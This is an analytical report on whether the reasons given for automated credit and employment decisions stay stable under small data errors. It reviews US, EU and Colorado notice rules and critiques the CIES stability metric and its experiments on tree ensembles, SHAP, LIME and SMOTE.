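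The lender must disclose the principal reasons for refusing credit, and these must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". If a credit scoring system produced the refusal, the lender may name only factors "actually scored" in that system and must include every factor that was a principal reason. It must do so even when the applicant can't see what a factor has to do with creditworthiness. The CFPB's example is the age of a car. The CFPB doesn't require a specific number of reasons but considers more than four unlikely to help. It also requires little detail, so the lender can name "length of residence" without adding that the applicant's residence was too short.

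When a model and a loan officer both assess an application, the reasons given for a refusal must come from the stage the applicant failed. If the score falls in a grey band, too low to approve and too high to refuse, and the officer then refuses the loan, the reasons must come from both stages. SHAP values explain only the model's score, so they could supply only some of those reasons.

The CFPB also describes two ways to pick the reasons, which use different reference cases. The lender can look for the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of people who scored at or slightly above the minimum, or furthest below the average of all applicants. The choice can change the answer, as these invented points show:

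| Factor | Applicant's points | Average just above the minimum | Shortfall | Average of all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card utilization | 10 | 22 | 12 | 24 | 14 |
| Length of credit history | 12 | 18 | 6 | 30 | 18 |

This applicant's main problem is card utilization if the lender compares her with people who barely passed, but her short credit history if it compares her with everyone. Regulation B allows either method, so a refusal can have more than one correct ranking of reasons. But each method gives the same ranking every time, and small errors rarely matter on a scorecard. On Poretschkin and Naeven's scorecard, correcting a monthly income from 3,000 to 3,060 would change nothing, because both figures fall in the same interval.

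Lenders may also use any other method whose results are "substantially similar" to those of either one. A lender that uses a tree ensemble has to rely on this provision, because the ensemble doesn't give each factor a separate score that the lender could compare with an average. The commentary does not explain how similar the results must be, or how a lender could show similarity to a method that it cannot run on its own model.

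### What the CFPB withdrew and what it kept

The CFPB issued two circulars that addressed lenders' use of AI models, but its *Withdrawn Guidance* shows that it withdrew both on 12 May 2025. As the law firm Greenberg Traurig explained in *CFPB Circular 2022-03* (2022), the bureau's position in the first was that lenders had to give precise reasons even if their algorithms were too complex for them to identify those reasons. The second, *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023), added that lenders could not rely on the checklist in the bureau's sample forms when the listed reasons didn't accurately or specifically identify the real ones.

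*CFPB Circular on AI Credit Denials at Odds With Existing Law* (2023), from the law firm Covington, argued that the later circular created legal uncertainty and objected that the bureau had issued it without public input. But the circulars were policy statements addressed to enforcement agencies, and their withdrawal left Regulation B in place. An appendix to the regulation, which CustomsMobile reproduced as of August 2026, already provides that a lender can't satisfy the duty by ticking the closest reason on the form. For example, a lender that considers only references from banks should write "insufficient bank references", not "insufficient credit references". The withdrawal removed an explicit warning that complexity is no excuse, but the commentary makes no exception for complex models.

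The CFPB then amended Regulation B itself in April 2026. According to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026), the amendment took effect on 21 July and removed liability for disparate impact, where a neutral policy disproportionately harms a protected group. It also narrowed the ban on discouraging applicants and restricted special credit programs. In *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* (2026), the National Consumer Law Center, which opposes the amendment, lists adverse action notices among the parts left unchanged. A federal court could strike down the amendment in a pending lawsuit, but lenders will owe applicants the same reasons either way because the amendment did not change the notice duty.

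### Refused credit in the European Union

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets people subject to many kinds of automated decisions ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" (Article 15(1)(h)). Article 22 covers decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects. People have a right to contest these decisions when the law allows them on the basis of consent or a contract.

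The leading case began when an Austrian phone operator refused a customer, known as CK, a contract costing 10 euros a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria found her not creditworthy enough. The Austrian data protection authority ordered the company to explain the logic, and the company replied that its method was a trade secret. It told CK that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight, and the information it sent her suggested that her credit standing was very good. A federal court found in 2019 that the company had broken the law, but the City of Vienna refused to enforce the decision. CK challenged this refusal before Vienna's administrative court, which asked the Court of Justice what a sufficient explanation must contain.

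An expert appointed by the Vienna court had already proposed that the company disclose, at a minimum, CK's data, the formula, the value she received for each factor and the exact intervals within which different data receive the same value. CK could have used those intervals to work out whether a small error in her record mattered. The expert also wanted her to have a list of the scores that the same rule had produced in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check what the company told her.

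In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, decided on 27 February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union did not adopt this list. It held that a person can require a concise and intelligible explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. Handing over a formula or describing every step would not be enough. The Vienna court could, however, find it enough to tell CK how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. If a company believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to the authority or court, which then decides how much the person may see.

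The Court suggested telling people which changes to their data would have altered the result. This would not have helped the hypothetical loan applicant notice that the reasons she was given were unstable, because correcting her income changed the reasons but not the result.

Article 18 of the EU's 2023 Consumer Credit Directive (2023/2225) also gives consumers a more specific right. It applies whenever a lender's assessment of creditworthiness involves automated processing of personal data, even if a loan officer makes the final decision. The consumer can ask for a clear explanation of the assessment, including its logic and risks. She can also give her own view and request a review. Member states had to pass the necessary laws by 20 November 2025 and must apply them from 20 November 2026. A consumer's exact rights depend on her country's version. If her country is late, she generally can't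 invoke the directive against a private lender.

The EU's AI Act will add duties for systems it classes as high-risk, including those that assess people's creditworthiness and those used to make decisions about terms of work, promotion or dismissal. Under Article 86, a person can ask the company using such a system to explain the system's role in a decision and the decision's main elements. This right applies only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights, and if other EU law doesn't already provide the right. The duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027. Because Article 86 depends on the same high-risk category, it will probably be of little practical use before then.

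### Colorado's law for lenders and employers

In the United States, Colorado has passed a single law that covers both lending and employment. Governor Jared Polis signed it on 14 May 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a legal challenge by the AI company xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). In late November, Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* (2026) still gave that date and noted that California's rules on automated decisions start the same day.

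The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) applies when an automated system materially influences a "consequential decision", such as one about a loan or a job. If the outcome is adverse, the company has 30 days to describe the decision and the system's role in it in plain language. The person can then have factual errors corrected and, where commercially reasonable, ask for a human to reconsider the decision. The statute doesn't list reasons among the notice's contents, but it leaves the details to rules written by the attorney general.

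The Colorado Department of Law's August 2026 draft of those rules, *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules*, would require a company to give the principal reasons "with specificity". A reference to the company's internal standards would be too vague, while "credit score and length of employment" would be specific enough. If a risk score was among the principal reasons, the company would also have to disclose the score and the data behind it. In *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI-Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions*, the employment law firm Fisher Phillips concluded that an employer could not use a tool for hiring or employment decisions in Colorado if its vendor couldn't produce the principal reasons for an individual output.

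The department has since adopted its rules. PYMNTS's *Colorado's AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026) reports that they expressly cover loan servicing and debt collection, neither of which the August draft named in its definition of lending. Other wording may have changed too, so the draft's examples are only a guide to what companies must now write.

Enforcement may be lenient at first. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, quotes the department's assurance that it will focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjust. He objects, on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce, that the assurance is not binding and gives businesses nothing concrete to plan around. A lender that reported an unstable reason in good faith would probably not be an early target.

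Under the Colorado General Assembly's text, a lender's notice under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act is enough only if it also meets Colorado's requirements. If the adopted rules kept the draft's standard, a lender would have to disclose a risk score that was among the principal reasons, although Regulation B does not require that disclosure.

Other parts of the statute may be more useful than the notice against unstable reasons. A developer must tell its customers about material updates, which include changes to a model's parameters that are likely to affect its outputs in a way relevant to its intended use. Outputs include predictions, scores and "other information" used to guide a decision, which arguably covers a list of reasons. On this reading, a vendor that knows retraining will change the first reason listed from overtime to pay would have to tell the employer, even if the scores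 barely changed. Companies must also keep, for at least three years, the records needed to show compliance. These may include version identifiers and change logs, which would help an investigator establish which version of a model produced a disputed list.

The right to correct data could also expose instability in the reasons given. Most refused applicants see only one set of reasons, but an applicant who has a minor error corrected and asks for reconsideration may receive a second set to compare with the first.

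### When an attrition score leads only to a retention offer

US federal law has no general equivalent of the credit notice for employees. In a 2024 circular, the CFPB applied credit-reporting law to algorithmic scores that employers buy from outside firms, but it withdrew that circular on the same day as its two circulars on credit.

In Colorado, the technician's raise might count as a consequential decision. The Colorado General Assembly's definitions include employees and decisions about compensation, and the exemption for routine decisions does not cover those that materially influence compensation. But an employer could argue that the statute covers only hiring, because it refers to "employment or an employment opportunity that creates or may create an employer-employee relationship". If the statute does cover the raise, the employer must give notice that it uses such a system, but it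 doesn't have to explain the decision to the technician, because a raise is not an adverse outcome.

That would change if the manager used the same score to deny him a promotion. According to the law firm Seyfarth, the August draft presumed that a score was a material influence if a decision-maker reviewed it and the outcome was consistent with it, unless the company showed otherwise. If the manager saw the technician's 0.62 risk of leaving and then denied him the promotion, she could not simply say that she had made up her own mind.

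A colleague who gets no raise because the model rates him as likely to stay has a harder case. He may be paid less than a similar employee, but the statute treats less favourable compensation as adverse only if it is reasonably likely to limit or fundamentally alter his access to an opportunity, or something comparable. A single retention bonus for someone else would probably not have that effect.

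European employees have a somewhat better argument. Mondaq's *How Much Information Needs to Be Provided to Data Subjects* describes the Court of Justice's 2023 judgment in the SCHUFA case, which treated a credit score as an automated decision when a third party "draws strongly" on it to establish, implement or terminate a contract. A raise changes an employment contract, so it could have a legal effect. If the manager weighs the report against what she knows about the technician, a human has made the decision, but if she approves whatever the dashboard recommends, he has a stronger claim to an explanation.

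He can also ask for a copy of his personal data without showing that any automated decision took place. The Court of Justice of the European Union confirmed that the right of access extends to a profile a company generates about a person. The right should cover the technician's score and, arguably, the stored list of reasons. If he asked in both January and April, he might discover the switch from overtime to pay before his manager did.

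The AI Act would probably class this attrition model as high-risk once the employer uses it to help decide pay. Article 86 still wouldn't help the technician much, because he would have to argue that a raise had harmed his health, safety or fundamental rights.

This leaves unstable attrition reasons largely outside laws that protect the person being scored. The manager relies on the reasons, and her employer bears the consequences if they are wrong. Where it applies, Colorado's statute gives the employer some help by requiring developers to disclose a system's known limitations. A vendor that knew its system's reasons often changed after small corrections would have good grounds to disclose this. Elsewhere, the employer would have to write a disclosure requirement into its contract.

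### Does a reason that a rounding error would replace meet the standard?

Article 15 of the AI Act comes closer than anything else in these laws to requiring stability. Under it, high-risk systems must be resilient to errors and perform consistently over their lifetime. The article applies to the system as a whole, and lawyers could dispute whether it covers a separate tool that produces the reasons. For credit notices in the United States, whether stability is required depends on the meaning of "accurately describe" and "actually scored".

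A lender has a good defence in the invented applicant's case. Card utilization and length of history swapped places after the correction, but both factors and income counted against her each time. Regulation B does not require the lender to rank its reasons, so a letter listing all three would have been the same before and after. (The Fair Credit Reporting Act does require a ranking by importance, but for the key factors behind a credit score, which the lender discloses separately.) Even if each letter gave only one reason, each might match one of the two methods the CFPB allows, as in the invented scorecard, where card utilization came first under one method and length of history under the other.

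The defence weakens when a reason drops off the list, because the lender may not omit a principal reason. Whether it has done so depends on why the list changed. Suppose the lender runs an explanation tool twice on the same record and model, and gets different lists only because the tool draws random samples. If a factor with a large effect appears in only one list, the other omits a principal reason, and a letter based on it would be inaccurate. The lender could still argue that the factors that differ between the lists were nearly tied, and that either was a fair choice for the last place.

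A change in the data is harder to judge. The model may have treated an income of $3,000 differently from one of $3,060, and the first letter may have accurately described how it scored the original record. The legal wording favours the lender, because it refers to the factors that the system scored and doesn't require them to be sensible. Critics could still argue that a reason which disappears when income rises by $60 was never the "actual" reason in any sense that matters to the applicant. Retraining raises the same issue, since January's reasons can accurately describe January's model even if April's model produces different ones.

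If a reason changes direction, the lender has much less room to argue. If a letter gives income as a reason for refusal when income improved the applicant's score, it misinforms her, however brief the wording. What counts as an accurate description of a complex model is disputed, but on any plausible reading, a factor that helped the applicant is not a reason for refusing her.

The European standard gives more weight to the explanation's purpose. The Court of Justice of the European Union reasoned that people must understand the reasons for an automated decision before they can contest it. An applicant has not had a fair chance to contest a decision if she gathers evidence about her card balance and then learns that the reason is now her credit history. The Court also held that Dun & Bradstreet had to explain the difference between the good result it had reported to CK and the actual profile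 that led to her refusal. An applicant with two conflicting lists of reasons could argue by analogy that the lender must explain the conflict. The analogy is imperfect because CK's information conflicted over the result itself, while the invented applicant received the same result twice.

No court appears to have decided whether giving unstable reasons breaks any of these laws. As the laws are now worded, instability is better treated as evidence of a breach than as a breach. That evidence is strong when the tool gives different principal reasons for an identical case, and weak when two factors of similar size swap ranks. The notice rules don't require a lender to test for instability, but bank supervisors' guidance on validating models may lead it to do so.

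Regulation B does give lenders a reason to run a stability check. It excuses a faulty notice that results from an inadvertent error, meaning a mechanical, electronic or clerical mistake that happened despite procedures reasonably adapted to avoid it. The lender must then correct the notice as soon as possible. A mistyped income could qualify. A tool whose reasons regularly change after small corrections to the data would be harder to excuse, especially if the lender knew about the problem. A lender that had never checked for the problem would struggle to show that it had reasonable procedures for avoiding it.

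## How far do reasons shift when the input data are slightly wrong?

A lender can use a perturbation test to check whether small mistakes in its records could change the reasons it gives. An analyst copies one person's record, adds small errors to the copy, runs the same model and explanation tool on it, and compares the new attributions with the old ones. Repeating this for many copies of many records shows how far the reasons shift. The model stays the same, so the shifts can't come from retraining.

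How far the reasons shift depends heavily on which errors the analyst adds to the data and how the shift is measured. Văduva and colleagues designed the Credibility Index via Explanation Stability (CIES) to add errors and measure the shift for business models, and tested it on the German Credit and IBM attrition data. Their results are the most direct evidence on this question, but the study has several defects that limit what can be concluded from them.

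### Why most small errors change nothing

In a tree ensemble, a small input error usually has no effect but occasionally has a large one. Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) explain in *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* that each question in a tree compares one feature with a threshold, so the tree's output stays the same until a feature crosses a threshold, and then jumps. SHAP values for trees behave the same way, because they depend only on which leaves a record can reach when some of its features are unknown.

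The invented loan applicant's first reason changed when a clerk corrected her monthly income from $3,000 to $3,060. With a tree ensemble, this can only happen if at least one tree has an income threshold between those two figures. That is quite likely in a large ensemble, since 200 trees, each five splits deep, can have up to 6,200 thresholds.

Explanations of other complex models can also be unstable. In *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018) tested SHAP and LIME on a linear model and a small neural network, using artificial data with two features. The explanations were stable for the linear model, but for the network they differed noticeably between some neighboring cases.

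### How CIES works

To compute CIES for one person, Văduva and colleagues make 20 copies of the record. In each copy, they add a random error to every numerical feature, drawn from a bell curve whose standard deviation is 3 percent of the feature's value. For an income of $3,000, the standard deviation is $90, so about two thirds of the copies would have incomes between $2,910 and $3,090. They leave categorical features, such as job role or loan purpose, unchanged.

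They then rank the features by the absolute size of their original attributions and give each a weight that falls with its rank:

$$w_j = \frac{1/r_j}{1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \dots + \tfrac{1}{M}}$$

Here $r_j$ is the rank of feature *j* (1 for the most important) and *M* is the number of features. The second feature counts half as much as the first, and the third a third as much. With 20 features, the top five carry 63.5 percent of the weight, compared with 25 percent if all features counted equally. The score is

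$$\text{CIES}(x) = \max\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{j=1}^{M} w_j\,|\phi_j(x)-\phi_j(x'_k)|}{\sum_{j=1}^{M} w_j\,|\phi_j(x)|}\right)$$

In the numerator, $\phi_j(x)$ is feature *j*'s original attribution and $\phi_j(x'_k)$ is its attribution in copy *k*. The formula weights the distance between them, sums it over the features and averages over the *K* = 20 copies. The denominator is the weighted size of the original explanation. A score of 1 means that no attribution changed in any copy, while a score of 0 means that the average weighted change was at least as large as the weighted size of the original explanation.

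Suppose a model's three features, overtime, pay and commute, have attributions of 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10. In every copy they become 0.21, 0.29 and 0.10, so pay replaces overtime as the first reason. The weights are 6/11, 3/11 and 2/11. The weighted movement is (6 × 0.09 + 3 × 0.09)/11 = 0.81/11, and the weighted size of the original explanation is (6 × 0.30 + 3 × 0.20 + 2 × 0.10)/11 = 2.60/11. The score is 1 − 0.81/2.60, or 0.69.

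This seems reasonable, but the score doesn't always follow what the reader of a list would notice:

| Attributions before | Attributions in every copy | What the reader sees | CIES |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30, 0.20, 0.10 | 0.21, 0.29, 0.10 | A new first reason | 0.69 |
| 0.26, 0.25, 0.10 | 0.25, 0.26, 0.10 | A new first reason | 0.96 |
| 0.30, 0.20, 0.10 | 0.27, 0.18, 0.09 | The same list | 0.90 |
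| 0.30, 0.20, 0.02 | 0.30, 0.20, −0.02 | The third reason changes direction | 0.97 |

An explanation whose first reason changes in every copy can score 0.96 on CIES, while one that keeps the same order throughout scores 0.90. CIES measures how much the numbers change, but a letter to an applicant gives only the order of the reasons, or just their names. The 0.96 is defensible because the top two reasons, at 0.26 and 0.25, were practically tied, but a letter with a single reason wouldn't show the tie. The score also barely falls when a reason changes direction, which is the most serious kind of instability.

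Averaging over copies can also hide rare but large changes. If one copy in 20 changed as in the first row and the other 19 didn't change, the score would be 0.98.

Dividing by the size of the explanation causes a different problem. If the original attributions were 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01, moving just 0.01 between the first two would give a score of 0.65. The same change in an explanation ten times as large would give 0.97. An employee whose attributions are all small can therefore get a very low score, even though nobody would act on such weak reasons. Anyone using the score should check how large the attributions were before treating a low score as a warning.

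### Counting shared reasons and looking for the worst case

Top-3 overlap is closer to what people read. An analyst lists the three largest attributions before and after the error, then divides the number of features that appear on both lists by the number that appear on at least one. If two of the three reasons remain, the overlap is 2/4, or 0.5. *Rethinking Robustness* (2025) mentions this kind of count as an established measure, along with rank correlations, which compare the whole order of two lists.

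Top-3 overlap suits a letter that names a few unranked reasons, because it falls only when a reason drops off the list. It ignores order, so it would be 1 for every row of the table above. A manager who reads only the first reason needs a simpler measure, the share of copies in which that reason changes. Neither measure would detect the change of direction unless the analyst counted a reason with a reversed sign as a new one.

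Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola's measure looks for the worst case. It is a local version of the Lipschitz constant, which in calculus limits how fast a function can change. For a person *x*, they search among similar cases for the one that maximizes

$$\frac{\lVert \phi(x) - \phi(x') \rVert}{\lVert x - x' \rVert}$$

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola measure how far an explanation shifts by dividing the distance between two explanations by the distance between the two records they explain. A high value means that a small change in the record can cause a large change in the explanation. For categorical data, where "slightly different" has no obvious meaning, they compare the person only with real people in the test data who have similar records. They say that no value is ideal for every purpose, and use the measure only to compare explanation methods.

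The measure suits smooth models better than trees. In the example that scored 0.69, the explanation moved by about 0.127. If the two records were 0.05 apart, the ratio of movement to distance would be about 2.5, but if they were only 0.001 apart, on either side of a threshold, it would be about 127. The ratio can grow without limit as the two records approach the threshold, so for a tree ensemble the result depends on how close to a threshold the search gets.

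Văduva and colleagues used a simplified version. They took the highest ratio among their 20 random copies and converted it to a scale on which 1 is perfectly stable, then averaged the results over all datasets and training conditions. The random forest scored 0.927 on CIES and 0.839 on the Lipschitz scale. The other three models were boosted ensembles. CatBoost scored 0.924 and 0.307, LightGBM 0.863 and 0.144, and XGBoost 0.848 and 0.159.

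Văduva and colleagues attribute the gap to unimportant features, whose attributions can jump without affecting the top reasons. That may be part of the explanation, but units could also matter. By default, standard SHAP software explains a random forest's output as a probability and a boosted model's as log-odds. A small change in risk is at least four times as large in log-odds as in probability. This raises the Lipschitz ratio but not CIES, which divides by the size of the explanation. If Văduva and colleagues kept the default settings, some of the boosted models' apparent fragility comes from the choice of units.

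### What the tests on credit and attrition data found

Văduva and colleagues tested the four models on German Credit, IBM HR Attrition and a dataset of telephone customers who might cancel their contracts. They trained each model twice, once on the data as it was and once after using SMOTE to balance the two outcomes, and computed CIES for 100 test cases each time. These are the average scores for the two datasets that concern borrowers and employees:

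| Model | German Credit, original | German Credit, SMOTE | Attrition, original | Attrition, SMOTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.973 | 0.959 | 0.936 | 0.772 |
| CatBoost | 0.969 | 0.956 | 0.961 | 0.867 |
| LightGBM | 0.930 | 0.905 | 0.936 | 0.700 |
| XGBoost | 0.894 | 0.910 | 0.808 | 0.761 |

On German Credit, all the scores are between 0.89 and 0.97, and SMOTE makes little difference. On the attrition data, every model becomes less stable with SMOTE, and LightGBM's score falls the most, from 0.936 to 0.700. A score of 0.700 is close to that of the worked example in which the first reason changed in every copy. However, many different shifts in the reasons can produce the same score, and the results tables don't show how often the first reason changed, so it may not have changed for most employees.

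The averages hide large differences between employees. With LightGBM and SMOTE, individual scores ranged from 0.0 to 0.89. LightGBM's predictions were correct for 87.4 percent of employees, so an employer that checked only accuracy would have seen no sign of a problem.

Across the study, accuracy and stability were largely unrelated. Models with almost the same F1 score differed by more than 0.20 in CIES. For the random forest, CIES overlapped considerably with the stability of the predictions, which matters for whether a stable explanation is also correct.

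Scores were lower when Văduva and colleagues replaced SHAP with LIME, which they did only for models trained without SMOTE. On the attrition data, the order of the models also changed:

| Model | CIES with SHAP | CIES with LIME |
|---|---|---|
| CatBoost | 0.961 | 0.652 |
| Random forest | 0.936 | 0.745 |
| LightGBM | 0.936 | 0.524 |
| XGBoost | 0.808 | 0.669 |

Switching to LIME here moves CatBoost from first place to third and XGBoost from last place to second, although Văduva and colleagues conclude that the comparison between models stays essentially the same. An employer who wanted the model with the most stable reasons would choose a different one depending on the explanation tool.

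The LIME scores also combine the effects of data errors and LIME's random sampling, which can change the attributions from run to run, as Conti, Parafita and Brando note in *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026). An analyst could separate the two effects by first computing CIES on 20 exact copies of the input. If LIME scored 0.75 on those and 0.70 on copies with errors, most of the instability would come from the sampling. Văduva and colleagues report no such control. Exact SHAP values for trees would score 1 on it because they involve no random sampling.

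To see how the size of the error affects stability, they varied it from 1 to 10 percent, using only the telephone data with SMOTE. Stability fell from 0.979 to 0.920 for the random forest, from 0.890 to 0.787 for XGBoost and from 0.882 to 0.761 for LightGBM. For the two boosted models, increasing the error tenfold only about doubled the loss of stability. If credit and attrition models behave the same way, a lender that reduced its typical error from 3 percent to 1 percent would gain less stability than it might expect.

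### Why SMOTE might make reasons less stable

SMOTE makes its artificial examples by combining real ones. Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues (2026), in *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic*, give the rule:

$$x_{\text{new}} = x_i + \lambda\,(x_j - x_i)$$

It takes a real employee who left, $x_i$, picks a similar leaver, $x_j$ (usually from the nearest five), and places an artificial leaver at a random fraction λ of the way from $x_i$ to $x_j$. If $x_i$ earned $2,000 a month, $x_j$ earned $3,000 and λ is 0.4, the artificial leaver earns $2,400.

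Balancing the attrition data requires many more artificial records than balancing the credit data. If SMOTE made the two outcomes equally common, about four in five of the leavers in Văduva and colleagues' training data were artificial, compared with 57 percent of the bad risks in German Credit. In the telephone data the share was about 64 percent. There, SMOTE lowered LightGBM's score from 0.879 to 0.821 but slightly raised XGBoost's. Stability fell most in the dataset with the largest artificial share, but three datasets are too few to establish a pattern.

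Văduva and colleagues suggest that LightGBM's way of growing trees makes it especially sensitive to artificial examples near the boundary between leavers and stayers, but they didn't test this. Another possible explanation is that SMOTE gives fractional values to features that only take whole numbers. *Predicting Symptoms of Amotivation and Anhedonia among University Students* (2026) points out that SMOTE treats all variables as continuous.

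Suppose a personnel file records length of service in whole years. A tree trained on real records will typically put a threshold midway between two whole numbers, such as at 2.5. For an employee with two years of service, a 3 percent error has a standard deviation of 0.06 years, so it will almost never cross that threshold. SMOTE adds artificial leavers with 2.1 or 2.7 years of service, while every real employee has a whole number. A flexible model can therefore separate the artificial leavers from the real employees by putting thresholds just above and just below 2. When the perturbation test changes a real employee's service from 2 to 2.06 years, it can push her over one of these thresholds, and her record then resembles an artificial leaver's.

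If this is what happened, the models have a real flaw, because they have learned to recognize artificial data. But the low scores exaggerate the risk to actual employees, whose records will never show 2.06 years. Repeating the test with errors in whole years would show whether this explanation is right. For codes that stand for categories, *Predicting Symptoms of Amotivation and Anhedonia among University Students* proposes a partial remedy, in which a separate model replaces SMOTE's in-between values with valid ones.

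Employers may not need SMOTE. Intharah and colleagues reviewed the evidence and ran their own comparison, in which SMOTE did not improve how well random forests and boosted trees ranked cases by risk. It did help the models detect the rare outcome at the usual cut-off of 0.5, but lowering the cut-off without SMOTE worked better. Lowering the cut-off does not change the model, so the attributions stay the same. An employer whose model misses too many leavers could therefore flag everyone with a predicted risk above 0.25 instead of 0.5 without making the reasons less stable.

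SMOTE can also distort the predicted probabilities. A model trained on data in which half of all employees leave tends to overestimate the risk when only 16 percent do. In *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, Liu (2026) found a small effect. Across five datasets, including German Credit, SMOTE raised the average gap between predicted and observed frequencies from 0.052 to 0.061, and a standard correction afterwards reduced it to 0.021. Liu also found that SMOTE slightly improved the ranking of cases, contrary to Intharah and colleagues' results. Neither study measured how far individual reasons move under small data errors, so Văduva and colleagues' finding about attrition remains to be confirmed.

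Oversampling can also change which features matter to a model, even when its accuracy does not drop. *K-IPO* (2026) tries to prevent this by accepting only artificial examples that preserve the original ranking of features. That ranking describes the model as a whole, so preserving it would not guarantee that the reasons given for one employee remain stable when the input data contain a small error.

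### Problems with the study

Văduva and colleagues report some inconsistent figures. For LightGBM on the attrition data with SMOTE, the score is 0.690 in the text, 0.700 in the main results table and 0.722 in the table of confidence intervals. These differences are small compared with the drop from 0.936 and probably come from separate runs. The claim in the conclusion that random forests and CatBoost score at least 0.87 in all configurations is harder to reconcile with the results, because the random forest scored 0.772 on the attrition data with SMOTE. An employer who read only the conclusion might choose a random forest for the situation in which its reasons were least stable.

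The confidence intervals are also too narrow, because Văduva and colleagues computed them by repeatedly resampling the 100 test cases while keeping the trained model fixed. Their published procedure splits each dataset into training and test data only once. A different split would produce a different model, whose reasons might be more or less stable.

The most serious doubt concerns the errors themselves. According to the published procedure, Văduva and colleagues rescale the data before adding noise. The usual kind of rescaling subtracts the average from each value and divides by the standard deviation, so that an average income becomes 0. An error of 3 percent of the rescaled value is then 3 percent of the distance from the average, not 3 percent of the income. Suppose the average monthly income is $6,000:

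| Monthly income | Typical error if it is 3% of income | Typical error if it is 3% of the distance from the average |
|---|---|---|
| $2,000 | $60 | $120 |
| $6,100 | $183 | $3 |
| $18,000 | $540 | $360 |

On this reading, someone with an income close to the average gets almost no error, and someone with a low income gets twice the intended amount. (A value that is exactly average gets a small fixed error under a special rule for zeros.) An average applicant could therefore score close to 1 simply because the test hardly changed her record. The code may differ from the published procedure, and according to the study, its data are available only on request. Until someone checks, it is unclear whether "3 percent noise" accurately describes the error added to the data.

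The test also leaves out much of each record. Of the 20 features in German Credit, 13 are categorical and never change. They include credit history and loan purpose, which a clerk can easily miscode, so the test doesn't measure how such errors affect the reasons. Whole-number features hardly change either, unless SMOTE has led the model to put thresholds close to their values. The high scores on German Credit therefore show only that the reasons tolerate small errors in the few features that can vary, such as the loan amount.

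Finally, Văduva and colleagues claim that CIES is better at telling models apart than an otherwise identical score that weights all features equally, because the two scores differ significantly in all 24 combinations of dataset, model and training condition. That difference does not show that CIES is better, since two formulas applied to the same explanations will usually give different numbers. Adding 0.05 to every unweighted score would also produce a significant difference without improving the score.

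Their own figures suggest that the weights matter little for comparing models. Averaged over all conditions, the gap between the most and least stable models is 0.079 with the CIES weights and 0.133 with equal weights, so equal weights separate the models more widely. All five weighting schemes they tried put the four models in the same order. To show that the CIES weights are better, a study would need an outside standard, such as whether the score predicts when a manager would choose a different remedy.

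The mathematical link they draw between CIES and the Lipschitz measure is correct but similarly uninformative here. They prove that CIES can't fall below a limit set by the Lipschitz constant, and report that all 720 cases they checked obeyed this limit. If they estimated the constant from the same copies they used for CIES, as their formula suggests, every case was guaranteed to obey it.

### How wrong are real records?

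Văduva and colleagues call 3 percent a conservative estimate of the errors in business data. They later call 5 percent conservative for many real settings, and give no source for either figure. A single percentage may be the wrong way to describe such errors anyway. Each of their own examples of harmless errors corresponds to a very different amount of noise for different people:

| Error | Effect on a small value | Effect on a large value |
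|---|---|---|
| Income rounded to the nearest $100 | Up to 1.7% of $3,000 | Up to 0.4% of $12,000 |
| Credit inquiries one short | 50% of 2 inquiries | 10% of 10 inquiries |
| Length of service three months out | 25% of 1 year | 1.25% of 20 years |

A 3% change is more than enough to account for rounded incomes, but far too small to account for a missing credit inquiry. For length of service, it is too small for new employees and too large for people who have stayed for decades. A better test would use a separate rule for each feature, such as rounding incomes, adding or removing one inquiry, and shifting start dates by up to three months.

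How often errors occur matters as much as how large they are. CIES adds a small error to every numerical feature of every copy. In real files, most entries are probably correct and a few are badly wrong, for instance because a lender recorded someone else's late payment under the applicant's name. If each of 20 entries had an independent 1 percent chance of being wrong, about 18 percent of records would contain at least one error. The average change in the explanations across all records could then be tiny, even if the first reason changed for a substantial share of the people whose records were wrong. A lender should report these two results separately.

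The type of error also matters. Conti and colleagues describe an experiment in which Pawlicki altered records by shuffling values, replacing them with the median or adding bell-curve noise. Shuffling affected SHAP's stability the most. Such large changes are more like a mixed-up file than a rounding error, so a test that uses only small noise could make a system look safer than it is.

Testing categorical features requires deciding which mistakes are plausible. A clerk is more likely to confuse two similarly named job titles than to record an engineer as a cleaner. *A categorical error sensitivity index (ISEC)* (2026) presents a measure of how easily small typing errors could turn one category into another, even before any occur. An employer could use a measure like this to choose which categories to swap in the test.

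Errors also tend to spread. If a payroll clerk enters the wrong monthly salary, any hourly rate or debt-to-income ratio that the system calculates from it will also be wrong. Adding an independent error to each feature produces records the system could never contain, such as a monthly salary that doesn't match the hourly rate. The analyst should instead change the original entry and let the system recalculate the rest.

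Another approach is to use the data to determine which changes are plausible. Käsbohrer, Mair and Jiang (2026), in *Assessing Explanation Fragility of SHAP using Counterfactuals*, generate realistic cases near each record and keep the closest for comparison. They report that small, realistic changes can cause large shifts in SHAP values. But counterfactuals are normally cases that would receive a different decision, and the reasons should sometimes change when the decision does. The method is therefore more useful for finding fragile cases than for estimating how often clerical errors would mislead someone.

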